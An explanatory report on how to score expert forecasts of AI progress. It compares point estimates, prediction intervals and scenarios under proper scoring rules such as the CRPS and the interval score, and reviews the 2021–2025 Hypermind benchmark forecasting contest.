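# Scoring expert forecasts of AI progress: point estimates versus scenario ranges

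## What is forecast, by whom and in what form

Forecasts of AI progress state what AI systems will be able to do, or what effects they will have, by a given date. AI researchers, experienced forecasters and research groups have published them since at least 2016. Some appear in surveys, in tournaments or on prediction websites, and others are trend lines or written accounts of how the next few years might go. Many of the dates have passed, so anyone can compare those forecasts with what happened.

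Most of these forecasts reach the public as a single number or year, though some analysts prefer ranges or scenarios. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, advises officials to build scenarios from forecasts and not to plan around point estimates. This advice is about planning. Whether ranges or scenarios also predict better over several years is a separate question, and the answer depends first on what each form commits a forecaster to.

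### One question, five kinds of answer

In the summer of 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public to forecast the highest score any AI model would achieve on FrontierMath by 1 January 2028. FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, most of which would take an expert mathematician hours or days. The research group Epoch AI developed it and reports the scores. The panel's background notes listed 19% as the best score at the time.

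The median expert answered 55%. The experts also gave a low figure, with a 25% chance that the outcome would fall below it, and a high figure, with a 25% chance that the outcome would exceed it. The median low figure was 38% and the median high figure was 70%. Suppose one forecaster had given all three numbers. Fitting a beta distribution (a flexible curve that stays between 0% and 100%) to them gives a full probability distribution, and the table shows this forecast in five forms. The two scenario rows are invented for illustration.

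| Form | Answer for 1 January 2028 |
|---|---|
| Point estimate | 55% |
| 80% prediction interval | About 25% to 82% |
| Full distribution | A probability for every possible score: for example, about 15% for a score below 30% and about 3% for one above 90% |
| Single scenario | Laboratories train models on large amounts of machine-written mathematics in 2026; gains slow in 2027 as the remaining problems demand new ideas; the best model ends the year at 62% |
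| Set of scenarios | Low: good training data runs short, 35%. Middle: recent progress continues, 55%. High: AI speeds up AI research, 85% |

A point estimate alone doesn't show how surprising a score of 40% would be. The interval does, and the full distribution shows this for any score. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compares two common ways to collect a distribution. Forecasters can put a probability on each of several bins, or they can name the values that match set probabilities, as this panel did. With only three such values per person, whoever fits the curve has to guess its tails. Murphy and colleagues warn that their own fitted curves may be less reliable in the tails.

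The low and high scenarios in the last row span 35% to 85%. This range has no probability attached, though it looks like a prediction interval. Under the fitted curve, a score has about a 72% chance of falling inside it, but the scenarios themselves are also consistent with a probability near 100% or only slightly above 50%.

People also confuse the spread of medians across experts with a single forecaster's interval. A quarter of the experts gave medians of about 41% or lower, and a quarter gave 70% or higher. That spread measures how much the experts disagree, not how unsure each one is, since ten forecasters could all answer 55% and each be very unsure of it.

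For yes-or-no events, forecasters give probabilities. For example, each panel member gave a probability that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics). Although a probability is a single number, this report does not treat it as a point estimate, because it already expresses uncertainty.

Percentages attached to scenarios need even more care. Murphy and colleagues wrote slow, moderate and rapid scenarios of AI progress to 2030, and asked forecasters what share of the panel would pick each one, at the end of that year, as the best match to events. The answers are predicted vote shares. A forecaster who is sure that 30% will pick "slow" gives the same figure as one for whom 30% is only a best guess, so the answers do not directly give the probability of a scenario.

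### What people forecast

Benchmark scores are the most convenient forecasting target. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. For example, SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, and OSWorld has 361 simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.

A percentage score cannot exceed 100, and the practical ceiling is often lower because some questions are faulty. In its review of a 2025 forecasting survey, Epoch AI cites analyses that put the error rate in SWE-bench Verified at 5 to 10%, so a perfect model would score between 90% and 95%. RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems, gives 0 for the starting code and 1 for a strong human solution, so a model can score above 1. Each problem has its own estimated maximum, and these average 1.82. Ceilings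 affect comparisons between forecasts because a forecast near the top of a scale can be only slightly too low. They also make benchmarks short-lived, since further progress no longer shows once models score close to the maximum.

The METR time horizon has no fixed top score. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A 50% time horizon of five hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person five hours, and its success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR also reports a stricter horizon at 80% success. The supply of long tasks still limits the measure. In Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours and her 20th percentile was 15 hours. For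 her 80th percentile, she expected a horizon too long for METR to measure precisely, though the true figure would probably be around 40 hours.

Company revenue is a rough guide to how useful customers find AI. Forecasters often work with annualised revenue, meaning one month's sales multiplied by twelve. If monthly sales climb steadily from $1 billion in January to $3 billion in December, the company takes in $24 billion over the year, but its annualised December revenue is $36 billion. A forecaster who mistakes the yearly total for the annualised figure starts a third too low. Cotra's median for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. The range extends further above the median than below it because fast-growing quantities multiply.

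Forecasters also predict milestone dates, especially the year in which we will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many definitions. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

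Even with an agreed definition, the form of the answer can mislead readers. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year they expected this to happen if it did. Someone who answers 80% and then gives 2050 as the median year has put only a 40% chance on AGI by 2050 (half of 80%).

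### Who forecasts, and how others collect the answers

In a paid tournament, organisers publish the questions and scoring method beforehand and give money to the most accurate entrants. The prizes are meant to make people try harder and report what they believe. But a large prize for the top few places can reward bold answers instead, because entrants with moderate answers seldom finish first.

Unpaid surveys cost less and usually have looser rules. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* let anyone predict benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, and skip any question. For the previous year's edition, the organisers used the median of respondents' medians as the group's forecast, which discards each respondent's uncertainty. Such surveys also attract a particular kind of respondent. According to Epoch AI, the 421 people who took the 2025 edition came mainly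 through posts on X and a newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

Prediction websites such as Metaculus keep questions open and update a crowd forecast as people change their minds. A reader may see only that figure. For Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* it was 42.4% at one point, with 22 forecasters. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* lists an equally exact-looking 65.7% for the same question, with 15 forecasters.

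A repeated panel goes back to the same people. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, sends out five or six questions roughly every month and pays experts $2,000 for a full year. It plans to repeat some questions annually, so that changes of mind become visible. Murphy and colleagues divide the respondents into groups that recur throughout the literature:

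- Experts: 339 people in the first three rounds, made up of 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.
- Superforecasters: 60 generalists with a record of high accuracy. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for a year in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored. Their record is mainly in geopolitics.
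- The public: about 1,400 people, largely veterans of earlier and fairly demanding studies, whose answers the researchers weight to match the US population.

All of these labels are slightly misleading. An expert on AI may have no experience of forecasting, and this "public" has had more practice at it than most people. Experts at leading AI laboratories were also less likely to respond than the other experts invited. They made up 18% of the experts invited but only 8% of those who responded. The researchers weight the expert answers to correct for such gaps.

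Other forecasts come from models. The simplest models extend a trend. For example, if a time horizon of four hours doubles every seven months, it will reach eight hours in seven months and sixteen hours in fourteen. More elaborate models start from the growth of computing power or add the effect of AI on AI research itself. The analyst still has to decide which data to fit and whether the trend will hold, but these judgements come earlier and are harder to see.

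A written scenario may draw on all of this. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, traces one path from the models available then to automated AI research. Sarma and colleagues call it the most detailed public statement of the view that more computing power and AI-assisted research will soon lead to AGI.

### Terms for checking a forecast

Resolution means deciding what the outcome was, under rules set in advance. The organisers will resolve the FrontierMath question using the score that Epoch AI reports. If Epoch AI changes the problems, they will pay for a test on the original set, and if a model turns out to have trained on the answers, they may adjust or throw out its score. LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, changes its problems over time, so a later and harder set could lower a model's score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts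 and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the question cannot resolve below the 33% that one model scored on a single quarter's problems, whatever models score on later sets. Sometimes no rule helps, as when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk categories after the 2025 survey had asked about its persuasion rating.

Lead time is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. A forecast made in July 2025 about 1 January 2028 has a lead time of two and a half years.

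Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them should occur.

For range forecasts, coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. About eight of ten 80% intervals should contain the outcome. One miss proves little, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster misses one time in five.

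Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are. An interval of 50% to 60% is sharper than one of 25% to 82%. Neither sharpness nor high coverage is useful on its own. Anyone can achieve full coverage on FrontierMath, for example, by answering "0% to 100%" every time. A useful forecaster gives the narrowest intervals that still contain the outcome as often as promised.

### Closeness, honest uncertainty and usefulness

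People discussing whether a forecast was "right" tend to conflate whether its central guess was close, whether its stated uncertainty was right, and whether it helped someone decide what to do.

Suppose the best FrontierMath score at the start of 2028 is 80%. A point estimate of 55% would be 25 points too low, but a range given with 80% confidence and reaching up to 82% would contain the outcome. If the score were 57% instead, the point estimate would look excellent, but so would the guess of a forecaster who had insisted on 54% to 56%, even though that range was too narrow to include the score. Judging whether a forecaster's uncertainty was right takes many questions, because a single question can show only how close a guess was.

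An accurate forecast may still be of limited use to an official. Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to show whether a given policy would change that chance. They prefer conditional questions, such as how the expected date of a capability shifts under different levels of investment. Two people can also accept the same forecast and act differently, because they want different things or can tolerate different mistakes.

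Scenarios can be useful even if they don't come true. Defence planners prepare for an attack they consider unlikely, without first agreeing on its probability, because it would do so much damage. A government can test one policy against early and late arrivals of AGI and see where it fails. Scenarios can also help people think about breaks in a trend, which extrapolation leaves out, and choose warning signs in advance. Sarma and colleagues suggest that if AI systems become able to finish several-week software projects on their own, planners who had assumed slow progress should revisit that assumption.

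This makes scenarios hard to grade. If an author offers the 85% path above as a way to test a policy, a final score of 50% does not make the scenario a failure. If the author offers it as the most likely course of events, it was 35 percentage points too high. Authors do not always say which they intend, and readers may mistake a planning exercise for a prediction.

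## How points, ranges and scenarios are scored

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Point estimates, probabilities and ranges each have their own formulas, but the CRPS can be used to compare a point estimate directly with a range. All the scores below are penalties, so lower is better, though some statisticians flip the sign and treat them as rewards.

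### Scoring a single number

For a point estimate x and an outcome y, the simplest score is the absolute error:

|x − y|

If a forecaster predicts a benchmark score of 40% and the result is 50%, the absolute error is 10 percentage points. The squared error, (x − y)² for a forecast x and a result y, weights large misses more heavily than the absolute error does.

Reporting the median of one's beliefs minimizes expected absolute error, while reporting the mean minimizes expected squared error. The mean and median can be far apart for fast-growing quantities. Cotra's forecast of AI company revenue, for example, extended much further above its median than below it, so its mean was probably well above the median.

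An ignorant forecaster can look skilled when the scoring penalty doesn't match the question. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated a volatile asset price over 100,000 days. An expert knew the process that generated the price and gave its true mean each day, while a pessimist always answered 0.05. The pessimist's average absolute error was 0.96, and the expert's was 0.97. When the expert gave the median instead, the error fell to 0.86. Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a point estimate should either announce the penalty beforehand or say which feature of the distribution they want. Point estimates of AI progress are usually medians, so absolute error is the matching penalty.

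### Scoring a probability

For a yes-or-no event, let p be the stated probability and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared difference:

(p − o)²

The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

−ln(probability of the actual outcome)

The two scores differ most when a confident forecaster is wrong. Someone who gives 90% to an event that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.81 and a logarithmic score of 2.3. At 99% the scores are 0.98 and 4.6. At 100% the Brier score is 1, its maximum, but the logarithmic score is infinite, and so is the forecaster's average, however good their other forecasts are.

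Both scores are proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a score as proper if forecasters can't improve their expected result by reporting something other than what they believe, and as strictly proper if only the honest report achieves the best expected result.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. Reporting 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 100% gives 0.30, which is worse because lower scores are better. If the organisers instead used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, |p − o|, the honest report would average 0.42 and the exaggerated one 0.30, so forecasters would have an incentive to report 0% or 100%.

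The organisers of the FluSight Challenge, a US influenza forecasting contest, made this kind of mistake. Until its 2018/2019 edition, the contest gave credit for probability placed within a set distance of the outcome. This was meant to measure accuracy of practical use, but Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that the resulting score was improper. The contest also used a logarithmic score with a cap on the penalty to avoid infinite values, and that score is improper too.

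A proper score gives forecasters their best expected result when they report what they believe, but honest forecasters can still know very little. Anyone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question gets a Brier score of 0.25 each time. Nane and Cooke (2024) make a similar distinction between rewarding honesty and rewarding quality in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*.

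### Why counting hits is not enough for ranges

If a range is graded only on whether it contains the outcome, widening it can never lower the score, and the uninformative answer "0% to 100%" always gets the top score.

Requiring the right coverage doesn't stop forecasters from giving useless ranges. To get 80% coverage on ten questions, a forecaster could answer "0% to 100%" on eight and give ranges so narrow that they would almost certainly miss on the other two.

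The interval score, also called the Winkler score, charges for width as well as for misses. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the score is:

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the nearest end, if the outcome falls outside)

For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds ten points to the penalty, compared with four for a 50% interval, where the forecaster claimed less confidence. The score is proper when l and u are the matching percentiles, such as the 10th and 90th for an 80% interval.

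The table compares three 80% intervals for a benchmark score.

| Outcome | 35 to 45 | 20 to 60 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 50 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 70 | 260 | 140 | 100 |

The narrow interval does best when the outcome is 41. On the upper side, the interval from 20 to 60 does better than the narrow one once the outcome passes 48, where both receive a penalty of 40. The empty answer always receives a penalty of 100, so it beats the others only when they miss badly.

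Width and coverage together are not enough to show which ranges are best. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a process whose uncertainty varied from one step to the next, and compared three methods of making 95% intervals over 100,000 forecasts. All three had close to 95% coverage. The method with the narrowest intervals had an average width of 3.79 and an average interval score of 10.64. The intervals based on the true uncertainty at each step were slightly wider, at 4.00, but had a better average score of 9.55. The narrowest method had a lower average width because it shrank its interval to a single point when the process was most uncertain.

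Some organisers collect several intervals and a median from each forecaster. The weighted interval score combines them. With median m and K intervals, it is:

[½ × |y − m| + the sum of (αₖ/2) × (interval score of interval k)] ÷ (K + ½)

This method works even when a forecast has few numbers. The hypothetical forecaster in the previous section gave 38%, 55% and 70% as the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for FrontierMath. If the outcome is 80%, the 50% interval scores 32 + 4 × 10 = 72, and the whole forecast scores (12.5 + 18) ÷ 1.5, or about 20. The median alone scores 25, its distance from the outcome. If the outcome is 57%, the whole forecast scores 6 and the median alone scores 2.

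### One scale for points and ranges

As the number of intervals grows, the weighted interval score approaches the CRPS. For a full distribution, let F(x) be the stated probability that the outcome will be x or lower. Then:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

Here 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if x is at least as large as the outcome y, and 0 otherwise. Each value of x gives a yes-or-no question, "Will the outcome be x or lower?", and the formula adds up the Brier scores for all of these questions.

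If a forecaster gives a point estimate of 40 and the outcome is 50, the forecaster was wrongly certain that the outcome would be at or below each threshold from 40 up to 50. The Brier score is 1 across those 10 points and 0 everywhere else, where the forecaster was certain and right. The CRPS is the total, 10, which equals the absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery note that the CRPS can therefore be used to compare single-number and probabilistic forecasts directly. Researchers have used it that way for forecasts of energy use.

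Gneiting and Raftery also give a second form, which is easier to calculate:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent random draws from the forecast, and E means the average. The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome. The second term gives credit for stated uncertainty and is zero for a point estimate.

Now suppose one forecaster answers 40 and another spreads all their probability evenly from 20 to 60.

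| Outcome | Error of the point estimate 40 | CRPS of the even range 20 to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 1 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 70 | 30 | 23.3 |

If the outcome is 50, for example, a random draw from the range is 12.5 away from it on average, and two random draws are 13.3 apart on average. The score is the first distance minus half the second, or 12.5 − 6.7 = 5.8.

The logarithmic score can't make this comparison because it needs a probability density. A point estimate puts all its probability on one exact value, so nearly every outcome would get an infinite penalty. The even range would also get an infinite penalty at 70, because it assigns that value no probability.

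The logarithmic score and the CRPS can disagree even when comparing two full distributions, because the logarithmic score ignores how much probability a forecast put near the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. One has a mean of 60 and a wide spread, and the other has a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. The first gets the better logarithmic score because it gave slightly more probability to 190 itself. The second gets the better weighted interval score, 88 against 104, because more of its probability was close to 190, and it would have better prepared a hospital planning its beds.

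### When a range beats its own midpoint

The numbers in the table follow a general pattern. Let w be half the width of an even range and d the distance from its centre to the outcome. Inside the range, the average distance to the outcome is (w² + d²)/(2w). The credit for uncertainty is w/3, so the score is:

CRPS = w/6 + d²/(2w) inside the range

CRPS = d − w/3 outside the range

The point estimate at the centre always scores d. Outside the range it therefore always loses, by w/3. Inside, the two are equal when w/6 + d²/(2w) = d, which rearranges to d² − 2wd + w²/3 = 0. The solution inside the range is:

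d = w × (1 − √(2/3)) ≈ 0.18w

The range scores better whenever the outcome is further from the centre than this break-even distance. For a range of 20 to 60, w is 20 and the break-even distance is about 3.7, so the point estimate scores better only if the outcome is between about 36.3 and 43.7. Its advantage is never more than w/6, or 3.3 points, while the range's advantage can reach 6.7 points.

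If every outcome from 20 to 60 is equally likely, the point estimate will score better than the range about 18% of the time. Its expected error is 10, while the range's expected CRPS is 6.7, a third lower. For a bell curve, the reduction is about 29%. Whatever its shape, a correct distribution never has a worse expected CRPS than its own median. This is because CRPS is a proper score, meaning that no distribution has a better expected score than the correct one, and a point estimate is a distribution with all its probability at one value.

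Real forecasters don't know the correct distribution. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere from 30 to 50, but forecasters state ranges of different widths around 40.

| Forecast | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|
| Point estimate 40 | 5.0 |
| 35 to 45 (half as wide as it should be) | 3.8 |
| 30 to 50 (correct) | 3.3 |
| 20 to 60 (twice as wide) | 4.2 |
| 10 to 70 (three times as wide) | 5.6 |

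The overconfident range still scores better than the point estimate, which the CRPS treats as a claim of complete certainty. A range scores worse than its own midpoint only when it is far too wide, which in this example means more than about 2.6 times the correct width.

*Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* also notes that a biased forecast can get a lower CRPS by stating more uncertainty. If the outcome is 70, a forecast spread evenly from 35 to 45 scores 28.3, while one spread evenly from 20 to 60 scores 23.3.

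One person's range can still score worse than another person's point estimate. If the outcome is 45, an even range from 50 to 90 scores 18.3, which is worse than the 5 scored by a point estimate of 40. Whether ranges do better in practice therefore depends on whether forecasters put them in the right place and make them wide enough to reflect their uncertainty. The advantage also disappears when the forecast has to be reduced to one number, since the range from 20 to 60 has a median of 40, the same as the point estimate.

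### Scenarios without probabilities

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. An author who writes three scenarios that end at 20, 40 and 60 but gives them no probabilities hasn't reported a belief that such a rule can score.

A grader can still measure the distance from the outcome to the nearest scenario, but authors can improve their result by adding more scenarios. With eleven scenarios, at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, every outcome would be within five points of the nearest one, and readers would learn nothing about what to expect. Checking whether the outcome falls between the lowest and highest scenarios has the same flaw as counting hits for ranges, since authors can always add a more extreme scenario.

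The alternative is to assign probabilities to the scenarios, and the choice of probabilities has a large effect. The table first gives the three scenarios equal probabilities, then probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%.

| Outcome | Point estimate 40 | Equal weights | 10/80/10 weights | Distance to nearest scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 10 |
| 60 | 20 | 11.1 | 16.4 | 0 |

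At an outcome of 40, the same three scenarios score either 4.4 or 0.4, depending on the weights. At 60, equal weights give the better score. A grader who picks the weights after seeing the outcome can make the scenarios look better or worse, so the author has to set the weights in advance.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York used judgement to weight each of their scenarios and combined them into a full distribution. Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, propose a statistical method for scenarios that have no weights. They start with a reference distribution, such as one from a survey of forecasters, and choose the weights that make the combined scenarios resemble that distribution as closely as possible.

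The weights given to scenarios depend on the forecast they are fitted to. As of December 2007, professional forecasters surveyed about the US economy saw little risk of a downturn, while the New York Fed put the chance of negative growth in 2008 at about 15%. Adrian and colleagues fitted the same scenarios to each forecast and got sharply different weights. They warn that such weights are generally not the probabilities that the scenarios will happen. Someone who fits AI scenarios to a panel's forecast and then scores the result is largely scoring the panel's forecast.

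Another problem is that most scenarios describe a single path. Even when three scenarios are weighted, their exact endpoints leave no probability for the values between them, so the grader also has to decide how much uncertainty to put around each path. Adrian and colleagues take that uncertainty from the central bank's main forecast, but admit that this may miss the unusual risks a scenario is meant to explore.

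They also describe a "backstop", an extra, deliberately wide scenario for outcomes that the others leave out. Its median is the middle of the other scenarios' medians, and its range runs from their lowest 15th percentile to their highest 85th percentile. This gives a scorable 70% interval, but no story of how those outcomes would come about.

A grader can also treat the whole scenario range as a prediction interval, but then has to invent its probability. If the range is 20 to 60 and the outcome is 70, the interval score is 140 for an 80% interval and 80 for a 50% interval.

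### Scenarios that depend on an assumption

Many scenarios are forecasts of what would happen if some condition held. Suppose a forecaster predicts that the best benchmark score will reach 85% if spending on computing power doubles every year. Spending grows more slowly, and the score reaches 60%. The forecast was 25 points too high, but the score might have reached 70% if spending had doubled every year. In that case, 15 points of the error come from the forecaster's model of AI progress and 10 from the slower growth in spending.

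Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, call these two sources of error "model miscalibration" and "scenario deviation". The two errors can cancel out. If spending more than doubled each year and the score reached 85%, the scenario would look perfect even though its model was 15 points too optimistic. Howerton and Lessler argue that model miscalibration matters more for decisions, because people use scenarios to compare the outcomes of different choices.

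They describe three ways to estimate it:

- Score only the scenarios whose assumptions turned out to be close to reality. This is simple, but someone has to decide what counts as close, and perhaps no scenario will qualify.
- Run the model again with the conditions that actually occurred, and use its errors across many cases to estimate how wrong it would have been under the original assumptions. The modellers must not use anything they have learned since.
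- Estimate from data what would have happened under the original assumptions, and compare the scenario with that estimate.

The last two methods need many similar cases with different conditions. Epidemiologists can compare the 50 US states, each with its own vaccination rate. Forecasts of the world's best AI model have only one history to draw on, and a written scenario usually has no underlying model that anyone could rerun.

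The remaining option is to score only the scenarios whose assumptions came closest to what happened. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, for projections that looked several months ahead. After the fact, they picked the scenarios closest to actual vaccination rates and virus variants, and weighted two scenarios equally where both qualified. They acknowledge that this can "tip the scales" in the scenarios' favor, because the forecasters used for comparison had only one attempt each.

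### How the choice of scale changes the winner

An error of five hours is more serious for a time horizon of six hours than for one of a hundred hours. Most scores, including the CRPS, depend on the units used to measure the outcome.

Suppose one forecaster predicts a METR time horizon of 2 hours, another predicts 12, and the outcome is 5. Measured in hours, the lower forecast is closer, with an error of 3 rather than 7. On a logarithmic scale, the higher forecast is closer, because it is off by a factor of 2.4 and the lower one by a factor of 2.5.

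The logarithmic scale suits quantities that grow by multiplying. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) shows that an absolute error on this scale measures the error in the average growth rate, multiplied by the length of the forecast. Suppose a one-hour horizon doubles three times, to 8 hours. A forecaster who expected two doublings would have predicted 4 hours, and one who expected four would have predicted 16. Each was wrong by one doubling, but the high forecast missed by 8 hours and the low one by 4. Scoring in hours therefore favours forecasters who underestimate growth.

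The scale can also decide whether a point estimate beats a set of scenarios. Suppose one forecaster predicts 8 hours, another gives equal chances to a stall at 1 hour and rapid growth to 15, and the outcome is 14. In hours, the point estimate's error is 6 and the scenarios' CRPS is 3.5, so the scenarios win. In doublings, the point estimate scores 0.81 and the scenarios score 0.98, so the point estimate wins. The result changes because the 1-hour scenario's error is about twice the point estimate's in hours, but almost five times as large in doublings.

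Benchmark percentages have a similar problem near 100%. Suppose forecasters predict 80% and 97%, and the best model scores 90%. In percentage points, the higher forecast is closer, with an error of 7 against 10. But the model failed on 10% of the tasks, and the lower forecast implied twice that failure rate, while the higher one implied less than a third of it. On the log-odds scale, which uses the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, the lower forecast is closer, with an error of 0.81 against 1.28.

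Log-odds stretch the scale near 100%, which makes sense only if a perfect model could score 100%. SWE-bench Verified has faulty questions, so much of that stretched region is unreachable.

The choice of scale matters even more when averaging scores over many questions. Misses on large quantities dominate the average, and errors in percentage points can't be meaningfully averaged with errors in billions of dollars. When Bosse and colleagues rescored European COVID-19 forecasts on a logarithmic scale, the models' ranking changed, though the combined forecast still came first. Sometimes large quantities should count for more. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* gives the example of predicting counts in countries of different sizes, where removing the effect of size would give each person in a small country more weight than each person in a large one.

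Whoever runs the comparison should choose the scale in advance and convert both the forecasts and the outcomes to it before scoring. Bosse and colleagues show that computing the CRPS first and then taking its logarithm makes the score improper. In their simulation, overconfident models scored best under this method.

### Comparing with a simple baseline

A CRPS of 6 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. To interpret it, analysts compare it with the score of a baseline, a forecast that anyone could have made with a simple rule. One common baseline assumes no change, and another assumes that the recent trend will continue. The comparison often takes the form of a skill score:

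skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score ÷ baseline's average score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill score of 1, one who matches the baseline has 0, and one who does worse than the baseline has a negative score. Dividing by a baseline can make a proper score improper, but Bosse and colleagues describe the practice as well established and largely unproblematic.

The choice of baseline can change a forecast's skill score from positive to negative. Beating a "no change" baseline shows very little when a quantity is growing fast. Suppose a time horizon of 4 hours has been doubling every seven months. A forecaster predicts that it will reach 10 hours in fourteen months, and it reaches 14, so the error is 4 hours. A "no change" baseline would have given 4 hours, an error of 10, so the forecaster's skill against it is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. Continuing the trend would have given 16 hours, an error of 2,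 so the skill against that baseline is 1 − 4/2 = −1.

Trend continuation needs its own rules, because a straight line and a steady doubling time can fit the same few data points and then diverge widely. An analyst who chooses between them after the outcome is known can again influence who wins.

A baseline also needs a range if the forecasts have one. As shown above, a correct even range has an expected CRPS one third below that of its midpoint. If the baseline is that midpoint, the range has a skill of about 0.33, even though both have the same centre. Howerton and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their no-change baseline a spread based on past variation.

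## Two forecasting tournaments on AI benchmarks, 2021 to 2025

Two tournaments collected full distributions for AI benchmark scores in 2021 and 2022, and enough of their questions have resolved to compare the forecasts with the outcomes. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, set up the first on the forecasting platform Hypermind in August 2021. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the second, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. Both included the benchmarks MATH and MMLU, and the same advances in language models surprised both sets of forecasters, so their results are not independent.

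### The Hypermind contest

Steinhardt's contest asked for the best score any AI system would have achieved on four benchmarks by 30 June 2022, and by the same date in 2023, 2024 and 2025:

- MATH: competition mathematics problems with free-form answers. Steinhardt's own research group had published the set.
- MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding): multiple-choice exam questions, from high school to postgraduate level.
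- Adversarial CIFAR-10: small pictures that someone has altered slightly to mislead an image classifier.
- Something Something v2: short video clips in which the system has to recognise an action.

Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, with more reserved for the later dates. Two further questions on computing power brought the total to $30,000. Hypermind typically pays its forecasters under a proper scoring rule. The 2022 round had 146 forecasters, according to *Personal forecasting retrospective*, the superforecaster Eli Lifland's review of his own results.

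When the contest opened, the best scores were 6.9% on MATH and 49.8% on MMLU. The table compares the scores forecasters predicted for ten months later with the actual results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |

Forecasters greatly underestimated progress on the two language-model benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, where the results were in the far tails of the forecast distributions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many forecasters had considered a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. The other two results were also away from the centre, but forecasters had given them reasonable probability. Forecasters overestimated progress on one of these two benchmarks, which tested resistance to altered images.

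The MATH result came from Minerva, a language model trained on mathematical text, which Google announced on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. If Google had announced it a day later, the outcome would have been the previous record of about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

This luck is a better excuse for the median forecast than for the distribution around it. Forecasters couldn't have known the date of one announcement, but they could have allowed for a jump of that size. Scores on Lambada, an older language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. Few teams had worked on MATH by 2021, which was another reason to make the range above the median wide.

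The forecasts for later years also underestimated how quickly scores would rise. In 2021 the Hypermind crowd expected a MATH score of just over 50% by June 2025, which Steinhardt wrote at the time seemed surprisingly high. Minerva reached that level three years earlier than forecast.

### Did Hypermind's website make the distributions too narrow?

Some of the narrowness in the forecasts came from Hypermind's software, which limited how widely forecasters could spread their probability. The limit varied between questions. When Lifland entered his forecasts in 2021, he complained that he wanted all of them to be substantially wider, and that a contest with prize money was failing to record how uncertain people were.

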